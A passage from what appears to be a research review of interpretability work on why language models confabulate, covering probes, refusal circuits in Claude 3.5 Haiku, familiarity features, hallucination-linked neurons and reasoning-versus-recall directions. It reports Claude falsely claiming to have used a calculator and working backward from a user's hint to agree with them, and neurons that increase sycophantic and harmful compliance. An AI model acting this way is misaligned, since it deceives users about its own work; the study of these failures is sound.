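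The probe had the highest average K for all three models and all four kinds of question. Its advantage over the best external score averaged 40 percent, ranging from 14 percent for Llama to 57 percent for Gemma. Llama's gap was small mainly because P(True) worked well for it. When prompted to judge answers, Llama could identify many right ones that it was unlikely to generate.

For 56 percent of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. For 9 percent of the questions, the probe ranked the reference answer above every wrong candidate even though the model had never generated it. The share was 7.2 percent when the model also had to give that answer a probability below 0.01. Average accuracy rose from 21.2 percent with greedy decoding to 23.7 percent with the sample the probe ranked highest. It would have risen to 32.0 percent if the reference answer had been added to the samples,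 so the model often failed to generate an answer that the probe would have ranked first.

This is the best evidence for a readable difference between true and false answers, because a probe that responded only to the fame of the subject would give every answer to the same question the same score. However, part of the probe's advantage may come from training, since it learned from about 2,000 questions and the external scores had no training. Gekhman and colleagues' definition also requires the probe to beat every possible external score, and they tried three. Recognising an answer that someone else supplies is also easier than producing it, as in a multiple-choice exam. Gekhman and colleagues compare the gap to having a word on the tip of one's tongue.

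### How a readable answer loses

Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, made the same comparison and studied the last step, when the model turns its hidden state into a word. Looking only at the first token of the answer, they asked whether an observer can read the right token from the middle of the network and whether that token then ranks first in the output.

They asked each of eight models 500 questions from PopQA. The models had 1 to 8 billion parameters and came from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. A model failed a question if the first token of the right answer did not score highest among tokens that contain a letter or digit. That token counted as readable if it scored higher in the middle layers than the first tokens of up to eight decoys. The decoys were answers to other questions of the same kind, such as other birthplaces for a question about a birthplace.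 Without them, the right token could count as readable even if the middle layers encoded only that the answer had to be a city.

Ruscio and Thompson used three ways of reading the hidden states:

- The logit lens is the conversion into vocabulary scores that Geva and colleagues used. It found the right token readable in 23.2 to 41.8 percent of failures, depending on the model.
- A tuned version first corrects for the difference between middle and final layers. It gave 33.3 to 42.5 percent.
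- A probe trained to tell right tokens from decoys gave 27.2 to 30.8 percent.

As a control, Ruscio and Thompson trained the same kind of probe with a randomly chosen candidate marked as right. It flagged 10.0 to 14.9 percent of failures, about the rate expected from picking one of nine candidates at random. So the right answer was readable more often than chance, but in well under half of the failures. The three readers also disagreed on many cases, and all three found the right token in only 9.8 to 16.0 percent. They therefore avoid saying that the model knows these answers.

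To explain how a readable token can lose, they define the selection margin:

M = logit of the right token − logit of its strongest rival

The margin M, the right token's logit minus its strongest rival's, is positive when the right token ranks first and negative when another token does. In an invented example, the right birthplace is Lyon, and the model gives "Lyon" a logit of 14.2 and "Paris", the strongest rival, 15.0. M is then 14.2 − 15.0 = −0.8, so greedy decoding picks "Paris".

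Each logit also splits into a baseline, which the token would get from the average final hidden state over all the questions, and a part that depends on the prompt. Suppose the baselines are 9.0 for "Lyon" and 11.0 for "Paris", and the prompt adds 5.2 to "Lyon" and 4.0 to "Paris". "Paris" still wins by 15.0 to 14.2, although the prompt added more to "Lyon". In real models, the baseline was higher for the wrong token in 66.9 to 82.1 percent of failures, and common tokens tended to have higher baselines. Frequency does not fully explain the failures, though, because when Ruscio and Thompson removed the part of the hidden state linked to token frequency, the right token came first in only 1.7 to 5.4 percent of them.

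In their main intervention, Ruscio and Thompson raised the support for the right token. Each token has a direction in the space of hidden states, and its logit grows as the final hidden state moves further along that direction. For each failure, they moved the hidden state along the right token's direction until the token's support matched the median among the model's successes. In the invented case, this might raise "Lyon" to 16.5. "Paris" would move too, perhaps to 15.4, because the two directions overlap. The model would then print "Lyon", with a margin of 1.1.

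After this edit, the right token came first in 83.0 to 92.2 percent of failures in the eight models. It came first in at most 0.6 percent after a random push of the same size, and in 2.6 to 7.6 percent when only the rival's support was changed. In five Qwen3 models tested separately, the edit's success rate was lower for small models, at 47.0 percent with 0.6 billion parameters and 85.4 percent with 14 billion. In most of the remaining failures, the original rival was still ahead after the push.

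It is easy to make too much of these rates, because the researchers pushed towards an answer they already knew and the result depends on how hard they pushed. When they used the lower quartile of the model's successes as the target, only 31.9 percent of failures recovered in the smallest Llama model. With the upper quartile, more than 94 percent recovered in all eight models. When Ruscio and Thompson matched readable and unreadable failures by their margins, the readable ones recovered less often in all eight models under the logit lens, by 6.8 to 16.3 percentage points. Readable failures should have been easier to repair if the edit worked by releasing an answer that the model had ready. The researchers call these comparisons provisional because of a problem with how they matched records, but the Qwen3 runs, which don't have the problem, show a difference in the same direction.

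When the researchers made the same edit while the model was generating text, the first token was right in 82.7 to 92.5 percent of failures, but the full answer was right in only 30.5 to 38.0 percent. The edit changes one hidden state at one step, and the model then generates the rest of the name without further edits. Some first tokens also begin several names, so an edit that favors "John" does little to determine whether the model continues with "Ford" or "Huston". This suggests that in many failures the model was missing more than the first token of the answer.

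Another experiment does not push the model towards a known word. Models sometimes answer a question correctly in one format and wrongly in another, such as when "Q:" replaces "Question:". Ruscio and Thompson copied the hidden state from three quarters of the way through the network in the successful run into the failing one, then let the remaining layers run. The correct first token ranked first in 55.6 to 88.9 percent of these cases, against 0 to 12.0 percent when the copied state came from a different question. There were only 18 to 45 pairs per model. Still, the result shows that support for an answer depends on how the question is asked, and that much of that support is in place before the last quarter of the network.

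These figures replace those in an earlier version of the paper, whose code normalised the final hidden state twice and so distorted everything computed from it. In Qwen2.5-3B, the logits reconstructed from that state matched the model's real first choice in only 16 percent of test cases. The earlier version concluded that raising the right token's support almost never worked in that model, and divided models into two types partly on that basis. The corrected success rate is 90.7 percent, and Ruscio and Thompson have withdrawn the division. Changes to the prompts may explain some of the difference, but a small error in reading hidden states can evidently produce a false finding about mechanisms.

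### Whether the model uses the signal

On the third reading of the question, which is about readable states, the answer is yes for the open models tested so far. An observer with access to a model's hidden states can distinguish many true answers from false ones, and Gekhman and colleagues' results are hard to explain by how famous the subject is. Whether the probes detect truth, recall or something like the model's own judgement is a separate question.

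The fourth reading, about control, requires the model's own computation to use the difference. In every case here, a program outside the model detected the difference. For the 7.2 percent of questions on which the probe picked out an answer that the model practically never gave, the information didn't determine the output. Orgad and colleagues raise the possibility that mechanisms favouring likely words override those favouring true ones.

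Some of the readable information affects the output. When Ruscio and Thompson removed the right token's direction from a middle layer in readable failures, the token's final margin fell by 1.4 to 3.5 logits, while removing a random direction changed it by less than 0.1. So the later layers were using evidence for the right answer, though not enough to produce it. But a model could use evidence for "Lyon" to choose a word and still have no warning that "Paris" is wrong, and so nothing to make it hesitate.

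Fewer studies intervene on signs of error. Duan and colleagues report that guidance taken from hidden states has great potential to reduce hallucination. Mila's *Why AI Models Hallucinate and How to Fix Them*, a summary of research by the Montreal institute, claims that suppressing certain internal concepts in the middle layers reduces false output, but gives no figures. Such results would show that outside intervention can change the model's answer, but not that the model makes a similar adjustment on its own.

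An outside program can also respond to signs of failure in a model's hidden states when the model itself does not. In *Geometry of Divergence*, Liang, Yu and colleagues (2026) tracked hidden states during conversations in which a model had to complete a task, such as changing an airline booking. The hidden state reversed direction between turns more often in failed conversations than in successful ones. The researchers built a program that watched for such signs and switched on extra reasoning when failure seemed close, which raised the success rate on one set of tasks from 24.1 to 39.6 percent.

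The probe studies may also miss the most obvious use of a sign of error, which would be to decline the question. Orgad et al. and Luo et al. both left refusals out of their tests of error detection because a refusal is easy to classify without a probe. If a model does use such a sign to decline questions, these tests left out the cases in which the sign worked.

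## The view that a gate decides whether the model answers

Many chat models decline some questions about people they have learned nothing about. To do this, a model must represent familiar and unfamiliar people differently, and that difference must affect its output. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), the full version of the Anthropic post on known-answer features, traces how this happens in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. The mechanism it describes is the closest thing to an internal switch that anyone has found.

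### The default refusal in Claude 3.5 Haiku

A single unit in a model usually does several unrelated jobs, which makes it hard to interpret. Lindsey and colleagues therefore trained a replacement model that imitates the original MLPs with 30 million features. For each prompt, they then drew an attribution graph, a map of which features raised or lowered which others on the way to the output. The graph describes the replacement model, not Claude itself, so they checked the graph by intervening on the same features in Claude.

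The first example used the name Michael Batkin, which Claude doesn't know. Given the bare text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", Claude continued with "pickleball". Next-token training rewards such guesses. When a user asked which sport Batkin plays, it apologised and said it could find no definitive record of him. Later training had discouraged guessing, but only when the model answers as an assistant.

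In the attribution graph for the apology, sports features promote the name of a sport, as they presumably did when the model answered pickleball. A parallel pathway promotes "I apologize" more strongly, through a group of "can't answer" features that are also active when the assistant questions a user's premise or says that it lacks information. Features that respond to almost any assistant dialogue activate this group directly, so it appears to be on by default. Unfamiliar-name features activate it further, and they also seem to be on by default whenever a name appears.

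The model can still answer when other features suppress the "can't answer" group. When asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, Claude said "Basketball". Features related to Jordan activated known-answer and known-entity features, and these suppressed the "can't answer" group, leaving it weakly active or inactive.

A simplified formula shows how the parts fit together:

c = max(0, d + u − k)

Here c is the activity of the "can't answer" features, d is the default push from assistant dialogue, u is the push from unfamiliar-name features, and k is the suppression from known-answer features. As an example with invented numbers, let d be 4. For Batkin, u = 3 and k = 0, so c is 7. For Jordan, u = 0 and k = 10, so c is 0. If the push towards naming a sport has a strength of 3, the model will decline to answer about Batkin and answer about Jordan.

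Lindsey and colleagues tested the proposed circuit by intervening on both prompts, and both results fit it. When they raised the known-answer features for Batkin, Claude named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. When they lowered those features for Jordan, it sometimes replied with words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified" (the prompt had asked for a single word).

Activating the unfamiliar-name features for Jordan was not enough to make Claude decline, which fits the gate view less well. In the simplified formula, though, raising u from 0 to 3 would still leave c at 0, because k is so large. So the failure might only mean that the suppression was strong, although the researchers list it among their unexpected results.

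They also had to push features far beyond their normal activity to get interesting effects, and they conclude that they have found only part of the explanation. They got satisfying insight from their graphs for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples come from that quarter. The examples are good evidence that Claude can use such a circuit, but they don't show how often it determines whether Claude answers.

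### How a familiar name can lead to a confabulation

The other two prompts each asked for a paper by a named researcher. Claude declined to name one by Josh Batson, who helped run the study. Its "can't answer" features were active, and its known-answer features were not. When the researchers activated the known-answer features, Claude made up an answer, and the effect grew the more strongly they activated the features.

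When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, who described models as "dream machines", Claude named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a well-known paper that Karpathy didn't write. Several of the known-answer features from the Jordan prompt were active, though more weakly than for Jordan. When the researchers strongly inhibited these features, the "can't answer" features became more active and Claude eventually declined to answer.

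The gate probably responds to the name rather than to the particular fact requested. A model that recognises a name usually knows the fact too, as when it recognises a basketball player and has learned which sport he plays. Claude recognised Karpathy and had learned that he works on deep learning, but it apparently could not recall the title of one of his papers. In the invented numbers, he might have u = 0 and k = 3, so c is only 1 and the push towards an answer is stronger. What the model has learned about Karpathy makes a famous deep-learning paper a likely choice, so the false answer is plausible.

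Claude may instead have learned a false link between Karpathy and this paper, in which case it recalled something wrong rather than guessed. We can't tell from the intervention which happened, because suppressing the known-answer features could block a false memory as easily as a guess.

Whether a model answers depends on the kind of question as well as on how familiar the name is. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026) tested four instruction-tuned models on invented subjects and 15 kinds of fact. If only familiarity with the name mattered, the models should have reliably refused, but they often made up answers. They did so more often when the relation was close to linear, meaning that one linear formula roughly converts the hidden state of a subject into that of the answer. The correlation between linearity and fabrication ranged from 0.58 to 0.84 across the models.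 A linear formula gives an output for any subject, real or invented, which may be why models decline these questions less often.

Developers can train a model to decline more often, but Cheang and colleagues found that the training transfers poorly to false answers that draw on real knowledge of the subject. Scoring rules that reward guessing may make models less likely to decline.

### Features for known and unknown names in open models

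In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) had already found features of this kind in two open models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B. They later repeated the main experiments on Llama 3.1 8B. To find the features, they used sparse autoencoders, small networks that express a hidden state as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary.

They collected thousands of basketball players, films, cities and songs, and asked the model for facts about each one. They counted a subject as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and dropped the rest. Then they scored each feature by how selectively it responded at the last token of a name:

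separation score = share of unknown names on which it is active − share of known names on which it is active

A feature that is active on every unknown name and no known name scores 1. Reversing the subtraction gives the score for known names. To find general features, the researchers took each feature's lowest score across the four kinds of subject and chose the features for which it was highest. The chosen features were in the middle layers. In Gemma 2 2B, the known-name feature responds to "12 Angry Men" and the unknown-name feature to "20 Angry Men", a film that doesn't exist.

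As a check, the researchers tested the features on 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. The unknown-name feature was active on 53 percent of the titles in Gemma 2 2B, 55 percent in Gemma 2 9B and 76 percent in Llama. The known-name feature was active on 6, 22 and 13.4 percent, respectively. So the features are informative, but in the Gemma models the unknown-name feature missed almost half of the songs. Some new titles may resemble old ones, and the researchers acknowledge that some may have been in the training data.

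To test for control, Ferrando and colleagues added a feature's direction d to the hidden state x:

new x = x + αd

They set α so that the push was about twice as large as the hidden state. On 100 questions about unknown subjects of each kind, pushing along the unknown-name direction made the chat version of Gemma 2 2B decline almost every time. Pushing along the known-name direction reduced refusals only slightly in that model and not at all in Llama. In one case, Gemma had declined a question about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist, but made up an answer after the known-name push, as intended.

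In another test, the researchers changed the model's weights so that no component could write along the unknown-name direction, and refusals fell sharply. This is better evidence that the model uses the direction, because it doesn't depend on pushing the activations very far. But the change removes the direction at every token, so the test can't show that the signal at the name causes the refusals.

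The researchers found these features in the model before its chat training, and the same features still affected refusals in the chat version. Fine-tuning therefore seems to have connected features that already tracked familiarity to a new behaviour. This is consistent with Claude answering "pickleball" outside the assistant format.

### Whether the features matter at normal strength

A large push can change a model's behaviour through a mechanism the model does not normally use. Ferrando and colleagues, for example, tested Gemma 2 2B on Leo Barnhorst, a player unknown to the model. Without a push, the model said he was born in Berlin. With a push of strength α between 200 and 400, it declined to answer, but at 500 it called him a professional soccer player, and at higher values some of its replies were garbled.

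Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, repeated the experiments on Gemma 2 2B using values that occur naturally. They paired a question about a known subject with one about an unknown subject and copied the unknown-name feature's value from the second into the first. They measured the effect as a fraction:

installation strength = rise in refusals after copying / natural difference in refusals

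Suppose, with invented figures, that the model declines 70 percent of questions about unknown subjects and 20 percent of questions about known ones. If copying the feature's value raises the rate for known subjects to 25 percent, the installation strength is 5/50, or 0.1. A strength of 1 would mean that the feature reproduces the whole 50-point difference.

Che and Li confirmed that the feature distinguishes known from unknown names and that a large push to it causes refusals. But copying its natural values transferred only a small fraction of the difference. The test can detect larger effects, since a separate direction for refusing instructions did have an effect at natural values. So the feature that Ferrando and colleagues identified is probably not the gate on its own.

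The gate could still depend on familiarity spread over many features. To check this, Che and Li used the average difference between hidden states at known and unknown names as a direction. In Llama 3.1 8B, copying the value along this direction from an unknown name strongly affected refusals, but copying it from a known name did little to prevent them. In Gemma, copying the value from a known name had the larger effect. Che and Li point out that removing one component may change little if others carry the same information. The Llama result could therefore mean that the model has several copies of the signal.

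*Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) also gives mixed evidence. It found that pushing along a familiarity direction changes how often a model refuses, which agrees with Ferrando and colleagues. It also found a refusal direction in a late layer. Pushing away from refusal along this direction lowered the refusal rate from 0.726 to 0.357, but the direction had no effect for well-known subjects. That lack of effect resembles the failure to make Claude decline the question about Jordan.

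*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) gives evidence that a model can detect an unfamiliar subject without having a working gate that makes it decline to answer. In one model, a direction in the hidden states perfectly separated real from invented subjects, but that direction also lowered the scores of words that begin a refusal and pushed the output towards fabrication. When the model was given "Capital of Norlandia?", a question about an invented country, the logit lens at layer 25 gave a probability of about 99 percent to "Nor", the start of the country's name.

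### Neurons associated with false answers

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, started from false answers instead of refusals. A neuron here is one unit of an MLP. The researchers asked six models trivia questions ten times each and kept 1,000 questions that a model always got right and 1,000 that it always got wrong without declining. For every neuron they then calculated its contribution to the layer's output at the answer tokens:

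contribution = size of the neuron's output / size of the whole layer's output

A classifier learned to predict false answers from these contributions, with a penalty that forced it to ignore most neurons. The neurons whose activity counted towards a false answer are called "H-neurons". They made up 0.01 to 0.35 of every thousand neurons, depending on the model. The table gives the percentage of answers the classifier labeled correctly, with the result for an equal number of random neurons in brackets.

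| Model | H-neurons per thousand | Trivia | Biomedical questions | Invented subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.35 | 78.4 (61.7) | 75.5 (59.4) | 91.1 (80.9) |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0.01 | 81.0 (61.1) | 69.5 (52.8) | 86.6 (57.4) |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.10 | 76.9 (62.0) | 71.0 (56.0) | 71.9 (56.9) |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.18 | 83.6 (65.2) | 72.0 (61.8) | 95.9 (58.2) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.02 | 70.1 (56.1) | 66.0 (52.9) | 43.1 (50.6) |
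| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.01 | 82.7 (68.4) | 74.3 (66.9) | 96.7 (69.6) |

The neurons predict false answers fairly well, but they clearly fail on invented subjects in Llama-3.1-8B. Like some of the probes, they may partly be detecting how famous the subject is.

Gao and colleagues multiplied the neurons' activity by factors from 0 to 3 to find out what the neurons do. Higher factors generally made models more willing to accept a false premise (such as that cats have feathers), follow misleading text in the prompt, drop a correct answer when a user objected, and obey harmful instructions. The trend wasn't always smooth, and in Gemma-3-4B agreement with users rose and then fell. The researchers conclude that the neurons promote "over-compliance", a tendency to satisfy the request even at the expense of truth or safety. If so, the neurons affect whether a model goes along with a question, much as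 a gate would.

The neurons seem to predate fine-tuning. Classifiers trained on the chat models also detected false answers in the corresponding base models, with AUROC above chance for all six models on three sets of questions. In most of the models, fine-tuning changed the weights of these neurons less than those of other neurons.

Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, replicated the prediction in two models with 4 billion parameters, Gemma 3 and a medical version of it. In Gemma the AUROC was 0.974 on biomedical questions, 0.811 on trivia and 0.628 on a set of web questions. The causal effect was much smaller. Silencing the neurons in Gemma lowered accuracy on trivia from 0.496 to 0.472, while doubling their activity gave 0.490. Because the researchers counted every refusal as a wrong answer, the drop could mean that the model declined more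 often or lost some ability to recall facts. They didn't test the model's general abilities.

Which neurons the method selected also depended on the data. Of the 22 selected for Gemma across the three datasets, none was selected for all three, and 19 were strongly correlated with neurons that the method left out. Cavus and colleagues conclude that the method finds a few representatives of a larger pattern of activity. Part of that pattern is shared across datasets, since classifiers trained on one dataset still worked to some extent on the others.

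Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, report a bigger failure to generalize. They trained classifiers in six domains, using five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The average AUROC was 0.783 within a domain and only 0.563 when they applied a classifier to another domain. This is evidence against a single signal for all errors. It is weaker evidence about confabulation, because in several of the domains the model chooses a label, such as the sentiment of a financial sentence or whether code has a security flaw, and choosing the wrong label isn't the same as inventing a fact.

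### What happens once the gate is open

On the control reading, the answer is a qualified yes, because internal differences do affect whether a model answers, although the known features explain only part of that behavior. These differences also seem to reflect familiarity more than truth. An internal mode would instead have to determine, once the model has started to answer, whether the answer comes from recall or invention.

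The Claude experiments don't show such a device. The sports features were already pushing towards a sport when Claude declined the question about Batkin. Raising the known-answer features removed the opposition to that push, and Claude named a sport. Nothing in the published graph suggests that Claude also had to switch on a process for inventing one. For Jordan, the push towards a sport came with information that favored basketball. The same machinery could produce both answers, with much better information about Jordan.

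Familiarity with a name may affect recall itself, as well as the decision to answer. Ferrando and colleagues report that certain attention heads, the parts of an attention layer that each compute their own weights, extract facts from a name and attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Pushing the model's activations along the unknown-name direction reduced this attention even for known subjects, and pushing along the known-name direction increased it. In Gemma 2 9B, however, the top unknown-name feature reduced attention significantly more than a random feature in only one of ten comparisons.

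This looks more like a mechanism that adjusts how much the model recalls than the beginning of a switch between recall and invention, though it could be the latter. With less attention to the name, the later layers would have less information about the subject, and the model would have to rely on whatever else made an answer likely. It could then invent an answer without a separate process for inventing.

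Che and Li tested this view more directly. A model answers more accurately when a question uses a subject's common name than when it uses a rare alias. If the known-name feature switched the model into recall, copying its value from the common name to the alias should recover some of the lost accuracy, but it recovered none. The result covers one feature in one small model, and the alias may fail to lead the model to the stored facts even when it is made to seem familiar.

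A second switch, separate from the gate, could still exist. The attribution graphs treat Claude's attention weights as fixed, so they can't show why the model attends to one word rather than another, and they wouldn't show a switch that worked by changing attention. To find a second switch, researchers would have to keep the gate open and change some other internal state. If the model then invented facts that it otherwise recalls, across many subjects and kinds of question, but remained just as willing to answer, that would be good evidence for a separate mode.

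## The view that reasoning runs differently from recall and guessing

A model can answer a question about someone's birthplace only by recalling the fact or guessing. With other questions, it can also work out the answer from facts it recalls or text it has read. Some researchers think this reasoning is a distinct kind of computation, and that models often go wrong because they recall or guess when they should reason.

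This view requires at least some answers to come from real intermediate steps, not only from text that looks like steps. The best evidence comes from Lindsey and colleagues, who traced several kinds of reasoning in Claude 3.5 Haiku using the same attribution graphs that revealed its default refusal.

### From Dallas to Austin

Claude completed the text "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". A person would probably work out that Dallas is in Texas and then name the capital of Texas. A model could skip the first step if its training text often mentioned Dallas and Austin together.

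The graph contained both a two-step route and a shortcut. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for the word "capital" to promote "Austin". The Dallas features also promoted "Austin" directly. So Claude used both routes in a single pass through the network, without writing anything down.

Lindsey and colleagues tested the two-step route by inhibiting parts of it. When they inhibited the Dallas features, the Texas features became less active, the features that promote naming a capital hardly changed, and Claude named the capitals of other states. When they inhibited the capital-naming features, Claude continued with something that wasn't a capital. To produce "Sacramento", they swapped in the California features from a matching prompt about Oakland. Some other swaps needed a stronger intervention, all of them to places that aren't US states.

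These results are good evidence that Claude computes intermediate steps, but not that it has a mode that produces true answers. "Sacramento" is a false answer to a question about Dallas, and Claude reached it by the same second step, from a state to its capital, that normally leads to "Austin". Each step is also a recalled fact, so the reasoning in this example is largely recall of two facts in the right order.

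Claude also planned ahead when writing verse. When it completed a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before it wrote the second line. Changing these features altered the likely rhyme only when the change was made at the line break. Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in about half of the poems they studied.

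### Three arithmetic prompts

The arithmetic prompts are more useful here because Claude wrote plausible steps for all of them while the computations behind the steps differed. For one prompt, which required the square root of 0.64, Claude found that the root of 64 is 8 and reached the right answer.

Another problem required the cosine of 23423, which few people could work out without a machine. Claude wrote that it had used a calculator, which it did not have, and gave a number. The graph showed no evidence of a real calculation. Lindsey and colleagues call this bullshitting, in Frankfurt's sense.

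The last prompt required the same cosine, but the user said they had worked the problem out by hand and got 4. Claude's next step was to multiply the cosine by 5, so it worked backwards from the user's answer, divided 4 by 5, and gave the cosine as 0.8.

Interventions supported this account of the backward case. Inhibiting the features for "4", "5" or division by 5 moved Claude's response away from 0.8. Inhibiting the features for the result of the division made the response less likely to begin with an 8. The researchers also changed the user's suggested answer. In the cosine problem, Claude's written steps always ended at the suggested answer. In the square root problem, Claude sometimes wavered but always calculated the root correctly and finished with the right answer.

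The backward case doesn't fit a simple distinction between reasoning and making things up. Dividing 4 by 5 is a real calculation, and Claude did it correctly. The result was unreliable because Claude calculated the number it needed to agree with the user, instead of the cosine. The result of 0.8 was close to the cosine of 23423 radians, which is about 0.755, but with a different hint the same method would have given a much worse number.

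The case without a hint is harder to interpret. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that Claude may have performed computations that their graphs missed. For example, Claude could have favored certain digits because the cosine of a random angle tends to be close to 1 or −1. About 29 percent of random angles have a cosine within 0.1 of 1 or −1, although those values make up only a tenth of the possible range. An answer based on that tendency would be between a calculation and a blind guess.

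If the question is about circuits, these examples support separate mechanisms, because Claude's numbers came from different features of the same network. But even correct arithmetic uses more than one mechanism. In addition problems, one circuit computes the last digit and another the approximate size of the total. The evidence also comes from a few artificial prompts for which the researchers had a clear guess about what they would find. They couldn't explain why Claude used the hint at all, because their graphs don't show what determines attention.

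### Attempts to separate reasoning from recall

An attribution graph covers one prompt, so it can't show whether a model has a general division between reasoning and recall. Other researchers have looked for such a division across many questions. Even if it exists, it may not separate truth from confabulation, because a model can reason validly from a false premise to a false conclusion, and it can recall a true fact without reasoning.

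In *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models*, Fartale, Kattamuri and colleagues (2025) make the most direct claim that recall and reasoning use separate circuits. They recorded the activity of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 30 recall prompts and 30 reasoning prompts. Some of the reasoning prompts were puzzles in which a model must infer the grammar of an unfamiliar language, such as Chickasaw, from a few translated sentences. The researchers then disabled the layers, attention heads and neurons that responded more to one kind of prompt than the other.

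Disabling the recall components lowered recall accuracy by 15 percent and reasoning accuracy by 2 percent. Disabling the reasoning components lowered reasoning accuracy by 14 percent and recall accuracy by 3 percent. Disabling the same number of randomly chosen components lowered both by 2 percent.

Separate circuits would produce this pattern, but the evidence is weak. With 30 prompts of each kind, a 15 percent drop is at most four or five answers. The abstract reports the same pattern in three model families, but the paper describes the experiment only for the Qwen model and leaves Llama and Mistral models for future work. Fartale and colleagues also conclude that early layers handle recall and later ones handle reasoning. But in their cross-validation, the layers consistently associated with reasoning were 1, 2 and 18, while those associated with recall ranged from 3 to 25.

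Some of the reasoning prompts also contain the answer. One says that Paris is the capital of France and France is in Europe, and asks which continent Paris is in. A model could answer by copying "Europe" from the prompt, so a component that favors such prompts may be involved in reading rather than reasoning.

Even if this result were convincing, it would be about two ways of getting answers right. Both interventions made the model less accurate, so each set of components seems to help produce one kind of correct answer, and neither is a source of false answers.

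### A direction between reasoning and memory

Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, come closest to claiming an internal mode. They argue that models switch between reasoning and memory according to their position along one direction in the hidden states. To find it, they took the hidden state at the last token of each question and computed

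r = average hidden state for reasoning questions − average hidden state for memory questions

The reasoning questions included school mathematics from GSM8K, and the memory questions included questions about less famous subjects from PopQA. GPT-4o divided a third set, MMLU-Pro, by scoring how much reasoning each question needed. The direction separated the two kinds of question in all four model families tested, across subjects and in both English and Chinese. Questions with higher GPT-4o scores also tended to sit higher along the direction, with a rank correlation of 0.840 for Llama 3 8B and 0.752 for Mistral 7B.

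The positions form a continuum rather than two separate groups. Programming problems, which need both memory and reasoning, fall near the boundary. So if the direction controls a model's behavior, it does so more by degree than by switching between two modes.

Hong and colleagues tested whether r controls the model's behavior by adding αr to the hidden states, with a positive α for reasoning questions and a negative α for memory questions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers before and after this addition.

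| Base model | MMLU-Pro, reasoning | GSM8K | MMLU-Pro, memory | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 24.2 → 33.5 | 49.0 → 53.1 | 41.1 → 48.3 | 33.4 → 35.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 29.2 → 44.7 | 61.9 → 63.5 | 37.5 → 50.1 | 29.2 → 30.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 20.8 → 21.7 | 35.1 → 36.2 | 37.8 → 43.6 | 30.1 → 30.9 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 11.3 → 16.5 | 11.5 → 12.3 | 19.4 → 25.0 | 19.2 → 20.1 |

Some of these gains are large, which suggests that the direction affects how a model answers. However, the researchers chose the sign of the push based on the type of question and tuned its strength on separate questions. The gains were much smaller on PopQA, the set most like questions about birthplaces, at 0.8 to 2.2 points. If models often invented facts because they were on the wrong side of the boundary, pushing them towards memory should have helped more.

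Hong and colleagues also took 184 questions that Llama 3 8B had answered wrongly and whose position conflicted with GPT-4o's score. When they pushed those positions to the other side, the model got 21 percent of the questions right. This result is easy to overrate, because the model had started with none right, and a push that merely reshuffled its answers would also have corrected some.

One of these questions shows how little the division between reasoning and recall has to do with truth. It asks how fast a sound wave of frequency 4f travels through air, given that a wave of frequency f travels at speed v. Llama reasoned that the wavelength would be a quarter as long, concluded that the speed would also be a quarter as great, and answered v/4. After a push towards memory, it stated that the speed of sound doesn't depend on frequency and gave the correct answer, v.

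The direction, at least as Hong and colleagues define it, also can't separate a question about Obama's birthplace from one about Brenda Johnston's. It reflects the kind of question the model was asked, before the model answers. Both are memory questions, so they would presumably fall on the same side.

Experiments on altered mathematics problems support a narrower version of the claim. Hong and colleagues used GSM-Symbolic, which has 50 variants of each of 100 GSM8K problems, with different numbers. Pushing the models away from reasoning hurt their performance more on the variants than on the originals, probably because they had seen some of the originals in training and could partly rely on memory for those.

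*Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) accepts that a single direction can separate reasoning questions from factual ones, but asks whether that direction stays the same after further training. This matters for a training method called DiRL, which measures the direction once and keeps it fixed while the model's weights change.

### Weights that many tasks share

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, looked for the division in the model's weights instead of its hidden states. Their method relies on the curvature of the loss, which measures how steeply the loss rises when someone changes the weights in a given direction. Near a minimum,

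rise in loss ≈ ½ × curvature × (size of the change)²

As an invented example, suppose one direction in the weights matters for all of 1,000 texts and has a curvature of 2 for each, so its average curvature is 2. Another direction matters only for reciting one memorised text. Its curvature is 500 for that text and zero for the rest, so its average is 0.5. Directions with low average curvature should therefore include many that each matter a lot for reciting a single memorised text.

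The researchers estimated these averages for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 from about 20 million tokens of text. They split the weight matrices of three late MLP layers into components and ranked the components by curvature. They kept the highest-ranked components that together made up 60 percent of the total curvature and removed the rest. The table gives the edited model's accuracy as a share of the original model's.

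| Kind of task | Share of original accuracy kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Factual questions with a source in the prompt | 93–99% |
| Factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

The edit damaged recall much more than logical reasoning, which is better evidence for partly separate circuits than the 60-prompt study. But it damaged arithmetic along with recall. In one problem, Seattle had 20 sheep, Charleston 80 and Toulouse 160. The edited model wrote the same steps as the original model, including the sum 20 + 80 + 160, but miscalculated the total as 220 instead of 260.

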